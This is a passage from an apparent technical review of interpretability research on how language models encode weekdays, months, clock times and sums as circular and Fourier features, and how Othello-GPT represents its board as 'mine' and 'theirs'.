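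The encoding is less familiar. Unlike column addition, it places 9 next to 0 and stores one digit as several angles, which can be inconsistent with one another. The evidence for this encoding is strong for some models, especially GPT-J, and weaker for others.

These models differ most from column addition in how they combine the parts of the calculation. In column addition, the tens digit can't be settled until the carry from the units is known. Claude 3.5 Haiku works out an estimate and a last digit in parallel, and in Llama 3 8B hundreds of neurons each add a little to the scores of many answers. In both models, the right answer is chosen because it gets the most combined support. A list of familiar variables could therefore describe each part correctly and still get the method wrong.

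## Circles for weekdays and months

Weekdays and months repeat, unlike ordinary numbers, so a circle suits them well. With the Clock algorithm, a model could find the day two days after Monday by turning two sevenths of the way around the circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in several language models and, in two of them, changed the answer by overwriting the circle. Later studies investigated where the circles come from and whether the points between the days mean anything.

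### Features that need two dimensions

A common hypothesis at the time was that language models store each concept along a single direction. To test it, Engels and colleagues needed a rule for when several directions belong to one feature. They define a feature as a function that gives each input on which it is active a point in one or more dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

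- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture, so p(a, b) = w p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)q(a, b). On a share w of the inputs, b is fixed at zero and only a varies, and q describes the rest.

Latitude and longitude roughly meet the first condition, because knowing one gives little information about the other. A code with a separate direction for each breed of dog meets the second. A circle meets neither condition, because however the axes are rotated, fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line contains more than two points of the circle.

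Real activations never fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely they fit. One index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. Seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon are a borderline case. A line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the days, so under a strict reading of the second condition they form a mixture. A circle with points between the days too would be a clearer example of an irreducible feature. Both indices are purely statistical and don't test whether the model uses the feature.

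### Circles in a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild any point on a circle from two dictionary entries, but both would have to be active for almost every point. Training penalizes active entries, so if the dictionary is large, it instead spreads many entries around the circle, with only the few nearest to each point active. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped entries that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

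In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the researchers formed 1,000 groups and inspected about half of them by eye. Three groups showed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the 20th century. In a ranking of all 1,000 groups by a combination of the two indices, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. In layer 8 of another model, Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and again found circles for the days and months. On these circles, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

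The autoencoder had no labels for weekdays or months, so an unsupervised method did find an unfamiliar encoding. The variables are familiar, though, and the researchers picked out the circles because they recognised them. They don't know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind, and say they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups. They could easily have missed a variable without an ordinary name.

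### Overwriting the day

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The number of days ranged from one to seven, and the number of months from one to twelve.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
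| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 arranges the weekdays and months in circles but can't do the task, so a model can represent the days in a circle without being able to count forward from a given day.

For the other two models, the researchers reduced the activations at the day's token to their five leading principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), where α is the number of the day. They then overwrote the activation with

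x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, W projects onto the five components, P is the fitted map, and P⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which maps back from the plane of the circle. The new day α′ enters only as a point computed from the formula. Everything outside the plane takes its average value, so the activation at that token no longer contains any other information about which day the prompt named.

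In the early layers of both models, this patch changed the output almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. In layer 8 of Mistral, the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one averaged −2.58 after the patch, so the new answer scored higher. The plane that the sparse autoencoder had found gave −2.01. Two layers earlier, that plane gave −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had lost its effect (0.029). The patches stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token.

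This is good causal evidence that a two-dimensional plane encodes the day named in the prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the model adds by rotating around the circle, because any arrangement that keeps the seven days apart could let later layers distinguish them. For instance, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B has such circles but does the sum in base 10.

Mistral's mistakes are also odd for a model that rotates. It got all seven questions about "seven days from" a given day wrong, although a full turn around the circle leads back to the same day. Of its 18 mistakes on weekdays, 13 were one day too early. The model could still be rotating but by the wrong amount, for example because it counts the starting day as the first.

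Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points all over the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day Mistral ranked highest. That day depended mainly on the point's angle. But they recorded only the top-ranked day, so the result would look much the same whether the model treats the angle as a continuous quantity or sorts it into seven sectors.

### A circle from word counts

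Circles can arise without any arithmetic at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this happens in word embeddings such as GloVe, which depend only on which words appear near each other. They score each pair of words i and j by

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur close together and P_i P_j is what it would be if they were unrelated. Training makes the dot products of the word vectors match these scores as well as it can.

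In English Wikipedia, the score for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so March and April have about the same score as October and November. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and prove that it leads to circles.

An invented example with the four seasons shows why. Suppose each season scores 2 with itself, 1 with either neighbour and 0 with the opposite season. The average score is 1. Subtracting it, which corresponds to centring the vectors, leaves scores of 1, 0 and −1. The points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these dot products, so winter, spring, summer and autumn lie in order around a circle, although the procedure doesn't involve counting seasons.

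With more words, the same symmetry makes each row of the score table a shifted copy of the row above. The principal components of such a table are sine and cosine waves. Pairs of months that are close together in the year tend to have higher scores, so the slowest wave is the strongest, and its sine and cosine place the months on a circle. The next wave bends the circle into a saddle, a shape that earlier studies had noticed in language models but not explained.

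The circle is also hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues deleted the data on how often months occur together and rebuilt the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the seasons, so a month's place in the year can be inferred from how often it occurs with them. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

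*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) supports the same explanation. In its experiments, small autoencoders trained on artificial "months" learn circles from cyclic correlations in the data.

A word embedding is only a table and performs no calculations, so a circle in one can't be a sign of modular addition. The language model Gemma 2 2B has a circle of months that closely resembles the predicted one. The simplest explanation is that it learned the circle from the same statistics, though the proofs cover only word embeddings. Weekdays probably follow the same pattern, but the study measured months, years and US states. Karkada and colleagues think that language models do use such shapes, but the shapes would be there even if the models didn't use them. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that token frequencies alone put spikes in the spectrum of number embeddings.

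### Seven spokes

If the circle were a continuous scale, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as midnight. Engels and colleagues had found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea directly in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B.

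They ran the model on 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each with all seven days, and averaged the activations at the day's token to get one point per day. They then drew a smooth closed curve (a periodic cubic spline) through the seven points. Before trusting any such curve, they checked whether the shortest round trip through the points visits the days in calendar order, and it always did. Seven points allow 360 different round trips, so this is strong evidence that the order is circular. The check doesn't test the shape of the arcs between the points, which comes from the spline and not from the model.

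To move a prompt's day s to a position u on the curve, they changed its activation a to

x = a + σ(u) − c_s

where σ(u) is the point on the curve and c_s is the average for day s. They did this at the day's token in layer 2, moved round the ring in equal steps, and measured how much the model's output and its later activations changed. The response came in steps. Little happened near a day, and then the output changed quickly on the way to the next one. The contrast grew from layer to layer, which suggests that the network itself sharpens it.

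Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity at each point with the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each number in the residual stream at layer 28 changes when each number at layer 2 changes slightly. Its overall size had seven minima around the ring, one at each day. The low regions continued inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel, hence the paper's title. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

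| Direction of the tiny change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large along the ring in two of the models, modest in other directions, and absent in GPT-2 XL. Earlier experiments suggested that networks react less to small changes around naturally occurring activations than around artificial ones, so the minima may mean that only the seven days are natural positions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how reliable this sign is.

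The pattern at the output could have arisen because the names of the days are seven separate tokens. When the researchers excluded those tokens from the output, the pattern weakened, but all seven peaks remained.

Steps alone don't rule out a continuous variable. A model could store a continuous position that its later layers round to the nearest day, since most sentences need only a day. Tests therefore also need to check whether any real input lands between the days, and whether its position there affects the model's output.

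### Looking for something between the days

Time of day is the obvious candidate. Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was 9pm on Monday", with 22 different clock times. The model clearly represented the time, but the plane of the weekdays contained only 0.2% of the variation between hours.

Within the plane, later times moved the activation towards the next day, as Engels and colleagues had seen. But the largest shift was 6.30°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If one turn of the ring represented a week, 6.30° would be about three hours, whereas a time close to midnight should be about twelve hours from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

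An intervention provided clearer evidence. The researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour that the model predicted. Steering the day's token halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. If the ring were continuous, we would expect a change of about twelve hours. Steering by the same amount along a direction off the ring that separates early from late times moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model's output is affected by a time-of-day variable other than the position on the ring.

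A point between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved 21% to 27% towards the centre but stayed on the spoke of one of the two days. The result held for six kinds of wording, but it is less certain for neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together to separate cleanly. Another limitation is that the researchers measured these activations at the full stop, and in their tests on web text the ring was much fainter after the day's token than at it.

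Finally, the researchers looked for unexpected meanings in nearly 50,000 short extracts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The activations seemed to fill the whole plane. The researchers then replaced the day in each extract with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter around each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters. The surrounding text had therefore mostly shifted all seven days together, since subtracting the average would not have removed a rotation around the ring.

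The extracts all ended in one of the seven day names, so they can't account for "weekend", which Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. That position makes sense, but it could be an eighth fixed point, and it doesn't imply that the model uses the space around it.

### Why steering late looks smooth

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had reached what looks like the opposite result in the same model. They also drew a spline through seven average activations, a method Gupta and colleagues adopted from them. But they took the activations from layer 28 of 32 at the last token, where the model is about to answer a question such as "What day is two days after Monday?", and averaged them over questions with the same answer. The ring therefore represented the day the model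 was about to name, not the day in the question.

Moving along this curve in 50 small steps changed the model's most likely answer smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Moving in a straight line between two distant days made the probability jump from one to the other. Distances along the curve correlated with distances between the model's output distributions at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances.

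Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve plays a causal role. At this layer, steering along the curve clearly gives more natural outputs than steering along the straight line. The comparison is not quite even, though, because steering along the line replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve replaced only 64 of the activation's dimensions.

Outputs should change smoothly this close to the end of the model, whatever the points between the days mean, because few layers remain and the logits follow the activation fairly directly. Suppose that Monday and Tuesday are the only possible answers, and that Monday's lead in logits falls steadily from 4 to −4 along the arc. Monday's probability then falls gradually from 98% through 88%, 50% and 12% to 2%, even if no real prompt ever puts the model at the midpoint. After a change at layer 2, by contrast, 29 further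 layers can move an intermediate activation towards one day or the other.

Gupta and colleagues checked this explanation by repeating their measurements on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Steering the day's token at layer 2 again gave a stepwise change, and steering the answer's position at layer 28 gave a smooth one, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the disagreement. But the two conditions differ in more than depth, because the first changes the day in the question and the second changes the answer.

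In both studies, uncertainty has its own dimension rather than lying along the arcs between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues had the larger Llama 3.1 70B add up to 20 days, which makes it less sure of the answer. The activations formed a series of separate circles, one for each range of numbers. The model's uncertainty varied from circle to circle, and the day varied around each circle.

The circular order of the days is well established, and in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B the plane of the circle encodes the day that the model uses. This is best described as a familiar variable with seven values, encoded so that neighbouring days are next to each other. The evidence does not support a continuous variable that runs round the circle. The months have not been tested as thoroughly, and Gupta and colleagues note that truly continuous quantities, such as colour, may give different results.

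## How Llama 3.1 8B adds months, weekdays and hours

A model that stores the months on a circle could find the month six months after August by rotating around the circle. If January is at 30° and each later month is 30° further on, August is at 240°. Adding six months is a half turn, which gives 420°. That is the same position as 60°, which is February. This is the Clock algorithm with a period of 12. Engels and colleagues had already shown that overwriting such a circle changes a model's answer, so it was natural to guess that models rotate around it.

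Feucht and colleagues tested this guess in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model takes another route. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. Their causal model has two steps:

S = offset + number of the starting month

answer = the month numbered S mod 12, with 0 standing for December

The same account applies to weekdays and times on the 24-hour clock, with 12 replaced by 7 for weekdays and 24 for times. Plain sums need only the first step. The researchers tested the model on every starting month, weekday and hour, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

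The model's mistakes are evidence against rotation. It answered every month question correctly when S was at most 12, as in "three months after June", but accuracy fell to 68% when S was between 13 and 24, and to 31% above that. If the model rotated around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Larger offsets explain part of the decline, but even with offsets of at most one cycle, most errors came from questions that wrap round to the start. The model also does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24. Engels and colleagues had found the same gap in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which could answer calendar questions but not the equivalent modular sums.

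### Where the two inputs meet

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) at the last token of the question, just before the model answers, to locate the calculation. They ran it separately for each task and each of three variables: the starting value, the offset and the answer. They trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly and tested on another 512. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) around the MLP of layer 18, where the results change.

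| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The researchers describe the inputs to the three calendar and clock tasks as separable with over 95% accuracy, which slightly overstates the accuracy for the starting month and hour. Immediately after this MLP, the IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points, while the answer becomes available. Patching the whole residual stream, a cruder method, gives results consistent with this timing. The offset reaches the last token at layer 15, and the starting value seems to follow by layer 18. Both inputs therefore reach the same position, and a single MLP does much of the combining.

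In plain sums, unlike the other tasks, DAS could not swap one of the two numbers without disturbing the other, though it could swap their sum. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two numbers are more "fused" than a month and an offset.

They then looked for the circle using the method of Engels and colleagues, and found one for the starting value at its own token throughout the model. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after DAS could swap the answer. This counts against the rotation account but doesn't rule it out, because the probes searched only the five leading principal components of the activations and could have missed a fainter circle.

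### The sum behind the month

A more direct test is to move the result of one task into another. Feucht and colleagues patched the model's state after "6+8=" into month questions at layer 18, replacing only the directions that DAS had found for the two tasks' answers. If the model represents the month question as a sum at that point, it should now answer "February", whatever the question. The patch worked for months about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without it. For all three tasks, the predicted answer appeared at least 40% of the time. The model did not answer the month questions with the number 14 itself, so later layers had converted it.

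The reverse patch, from a month question into a plain sum, separates the two accounts better. One month after February and five months after October are both March, so a model that rotated around a 12-month circle would be in the same state for both. But when the patched questions had the same answer month and different sums, the model produced different numbers, 3 and 15 in this example. It gave the expected number in more than 60% of cases and never named a month.

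Patching also worked on questions that the model got wrong. For example, the model failed to answer "June" for "twenty months after October", but the patch revealed 30, which is 20 + 10. For the month questions that the model got wrong, 63% of patches revealed the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

The 60% figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it processes months. The encoding could explain this error, because 14 and 114 occupy the same positions on circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The hundreds digit might then come from the plain sum that received the patch. If so, the error should be most common when that sum was above 100.

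These patches change what the DAS scores mean. DAS was used to search for "the answer month" and found a subspace that passed 85% of the swaps. But just after layer 18, that subspace holds something closer to 14 than to February. The label still passed because later layers turn 14 into February, so swapping in either one leads to the same output. Swaps between month questions therefore can't distinguish the two, and doing so requires a task in which 2 and 14 are different answers.

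Methods that start from human-named variables therefore had mixed results. "Starting month" and "offset" were almost exactly right. "Answer month" predicted the output well but was the wrong quantity, and none of the scores showed how the model encodes the sum. The sum is a familiar quantity, and many people would also count August as 8.

### Steering with probes trained on plain sums

Feucht and colleagues looked for the encoding by training linear probes at the last token, using only plain sums. For every period T from 1 to 150, one probe predicted sin(2π(a + b)/T) and another predicted cos(2π(a + b)/T). The periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. Longer periods were also readable but less distinct, and the researchers chose 50 and 100, partly because these suit base 10. When they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, they found circles with base-10 periods there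 too.

A probe can read a property that the model ignores, so they used the probes to write as well. "Four months after March" has the sum 7. To make the model behave as if the sum were 6, they moved its position on each circle to

α r_T (cos(2π·6/T), sin(2π·6/T))

where r_T is the distance from the centre on the original prompt and α sets the strength. The answer should change from July to June. Averaged over prompts, the intended answer gained probability in all four tasks, although the probes had never seen a month, a weekday or an hour. That is good evidence that the tasks share these directions.

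But steering required α = 10, which put the steered points ten times further out than the natural ones. Results also varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues take this to mean that the Fourier features at layer 18 may not fully override what later layers compute. Goodfire calls the steering story "compelling, but incomplete". Such a strong intervention shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they normally carry all the information about it.

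When weekday questions were patched into plain sums, the model gave numbers 4 higher than expected if Monday is 1, as though it counted Monday as 5. Steering, however, worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say that they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The two numberings are more consistent than they look. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and the weekday steering used only periods 2, 5 and 10, for which 0 and 10 are equivalent. Even so, a person would not choose to number the days this way.

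### Twenty-eight neurons

The next question is which neurons write the sum. Each neuron in the MLP writes along one fixed direction, d. For each of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of d lies within the subspace R that DAS had found for the answer:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A neuron that writes only inside the subspace scores 1. Few neurons scored high, and the researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye. For plain sums, 28 neurons passed it, or 0.2% of the layer. 26 neurons passed for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

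The selection relies on DAS, so any mistakes DAS made could affect it. As a check, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the first, ranked the layer's neurons by the estimated effect of each neuron's activation on the model's top answer. The 40 highest-ranked neurons included 17 of the 28 selected for plain sums, 20 of the 26 for hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons picked at random would include, on average, about 0.1 of the 28 for plain sums.

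The 28 neurons fall into groups by period. As the sum increases, each neuron's activation rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. Different groups write in directions at right angles to one another. In effect, the layer solves several small addition problems in parallel, one for each circle.

Each of these problems requires a multiplication, since the cosine of a sum contains the product cos(wa)cos(wb). Llama's gated neurons can supply it. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is

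SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

Here h is the incoming activation, after the usual rescaling, and g and u are the neuron's gate and up weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers close to zero. If g picks out the starting hour and u picks out the offset, the neuron multiplies a function of the starting hour by a function of the offset.

One neuron of period 5 does this. Its gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up weights respond when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. It therefore responds to "six hours after 15:00", where the sum is 21. Period 5 has 25 possible pairs of remainders, but the group has only six neurons, so the model can't have a separate neuron for each pair. Instead, the neurons respond to different degrees, each adding a vector in its own direction, and the sum of these vectors points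 roughly toward the right remainder.

About 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs between gate and up weights in this way on the hours task. The others receive both inputs through both sets of weights, but they can still multiply them, because a product such as (x + y)(x + y) contains the term 2xy. For plain sums, all 28 neurons mix the inputs. The same neurons evidently do the addition in all four tasks, but the inputs reach them in slightly different forms.

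### Adding 18 and 4

For the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00, the calculation on the four shorter circles should go as follows.

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Total | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504° = 144° | Remainder 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432° = 72° | Last digit 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396° = 36° | 2, 22, 42 and so on |

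Feucht and colleagues plotted what each of the 28 neurons wrote on this prompt. Within each of the four periods, the neurons' arrows combined to point close to the position of 22. Adding angles on a circle doesn't require the carry that column addition would use for 8 + 4 = 12, because an angle that passes the starting point continues around the circle.

However, these four circles can't distinguish 22:00 from 02:00, because 2 and 22 have the same position on all of them. The circles of period 50 and 100 could, but the neurons that write to them were almost inactive on this prompt, so something else must supply the rough size of the sum. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods, and the ablations support this.

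### Removing the neurons and keeping only them

The researchers first set the 28 neurons to zero, then kept those 28 and set all the other neurons in that layer's MLP to zero. The table covers offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
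| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

For plain sums, removing the 28 neurons lowers accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing the rest of the layer's MLP lowers it only to 86%. Most of the extra errors in the second test involve two large numbers, as expected if neurons with long periods were missing. Both tests leave the other layers intact, so the 28 neurons provide most of this MLP's contribution but don't do the whole addition by themselves.

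Without these neurons, the model still gets half of the hour questions right, far more than it would by guessing, so it has other ways to get the answer. Reversing the sign of their activations does more damage than zeroing them and leaves only 3% of plain sums correct. That makes sense for neurons that write waves, because a reversed wave points to the opposite side of its circle, while zeroing it only removes one source of evidence.

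The neurons also matter when the wording changes. On questions such as "Today is Friday. In three days, what day will it be?", zeroing them cut accuracy from 95% to 50%, while keeping only these neurons gave 98%. The model did poorly on some other wordings even before any ablation. It correctly answered 19% of questions about the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth, so ablations on those questions provide little evidence about the mechanism.

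Two of the 28 neurons handle parity and write in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only these two during month questions, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. So the model uses parity separately from the rest of the number, to distinguish neighbouring months that the circles with longer periods don't clearly separate. This goes further than the GPT-J experiments towards showing that the circles are variables in their own right, because those experiments replaced all the circles at once. But this ablation only removed parity and did not set it to a new value.

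### From 14 back to February

How the model turns 14 into February is unknown. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse this step, although it seems to cause many of the errors on month questions. Accuracy falls steeply for larger sums, which might mean that the model has learned a list of conversions that is reliable only for small numbers, but a faulty subtraction of 12 could produce a similar fall. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the answer smoothly by moving along the circle of months at layer 28, ten layers after the addition. The circle therefore helps this model to express the result, but there is no sign that it helps to compute the sum.

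The tasks were also narrow. They all required adding forwards, and none required finding the month four months before July or the number of months from July to September. Goodfire suggests that the model reuses one mechanism because it has a limited number of parameters, which is plausible, but these experiments don't test that explanation.

There is some evidence that the model also uses this mechanism on ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts, mostly web pages, encyclopedia articles and mathematical text, for groups of neurons that tend to matter together, without specifying any task. One group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 supported addition. In a passage about 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model was about to write "three" for the number of remaining cases. Removing the group made it favour "four". Nobody had named a variable before the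 search, though people still had to recognise the group as arithmetic afterwards.

There is less evidence from other models. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on month, weekday and clock questions. Changing an input worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer worked mainly in the last third. All three models therefore pass from inputs to answer fairly abruptly. The steering directions came from groups of prompts with the same named month and would work whether the model had rotated or added, so the experiment doesn't show how the models get from the inputs to the answer.

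In three smaller or older Llama 3 models, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*) found a small set of neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed on the same numbers in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the first format into the second. This repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The formats do share neurons, but the repair is weaker evidence than it appears, because the copied activations may already have contained the answer.

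Google's Gemma 4 12B shares less across tasks and formats. Juan and colleagues found that directions learned on addition kept about 77% of their effect on subtraction, and vice versa, when both tasks used the same format. Between typed problems and pictures of the same problems, the directions kept only 53% of their effect, but rotating and rescaling them raised this to 91%. So Gemma arranges numbers similarly in the two formats but represents them along different directions.

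## Board squares as "mine" and "theirs" in Othello-playing transformers

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 8 × 8 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change squares some way from the new disc, so working out the board from a list of moves requires calculation.

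In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on such lists, without the rules, the colours or any picture of the board. The model has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a separate token for each of the 60 playable squares. Its training data was 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained with one of the four possible opening moves excluded from its data had an error rate of 0.02%.

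### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square from the activations as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1% depending on the layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network, where the error was at least 26.7%. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, although on the untrained network they did hardly better than linear ones.

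*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that the non-linear probe, rather than the model, worked out the board. Li and colleagues ran a causal test that bears on this. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the model continue. For an edited board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the model's top N predictions and counted the moves that were missing or wrong. The average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when the activations were not edited. Edits that produced boards no legal game could reach worked just as well. They conclude that the model's representation of the board is "nonlinear in an essential way".

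The edits are good evidence that the model uses the board to predict moves, but they could not show that it stores the board as black and white. When black is about to move, changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing it from the mover's to the opponent's, and both descriptions predict the same new moves. Similarly, the swaps between month questions in Llama 3.1 8B couldn't separate "February" from 14.

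### Relabelling the squares

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same trained network and changed only the labels. A disc counts as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belongs to the opponent. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
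|---|---|---|
| None, always choosing the likeliest colour for that square and move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels also made editing the board much simpler. To turn one of "their" discs into one of "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the earlier gradient method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors.

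### One square over two moves

The opening of a game shows why the first linear probes failed. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5 and captures D5, then White plays C4 and captures D4.

| Position | Next to move | E5 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | Black, mine | Black, mine |
| After black plays C5 | White | Black, theirs | Black, theirs |
| After white plays C4 | Black | Black, mine | White, theirs |

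The disc on E5 stays black throughout, but its label switches between "mine" and "theirs" with every move. On the second move, the disc on D4 changes colour but remains "theirs".

Suppose the activations hold two numbers that a linear probe can read. For an occupied square, m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and t is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe for colour has to calculate αm + βt + γ and answer "black" when the result is positive. There are two ways for a disc to be black and two for it to be white:

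- Black requires α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0. Adding these gives γ > 0.
- White requires α − β + γ < 0 and −α + β + γ < 0. Adding these gives γ < 0.

No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, even though m and t together determine the colour exactly. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the colour, because m × t = (|m + t| − |m − t|)/2, and two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, as they do in the Pizza algorithm. The non-linear probe could therefore have recovered the colours from a board that the model stores linearly as "mine" and "theirs".

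The linear colour probes' error rate fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that classified all of these correctly and the colour of each disc at chance would be right about 76% of the time, close to the accuracy those probes achieved. Nanda also trained a colour probe on black's turns alone, where colour and ownership coincide. It was nearly perfect on those turns, and it worked fairly well on white's turns once its black and white outputs were swapped.

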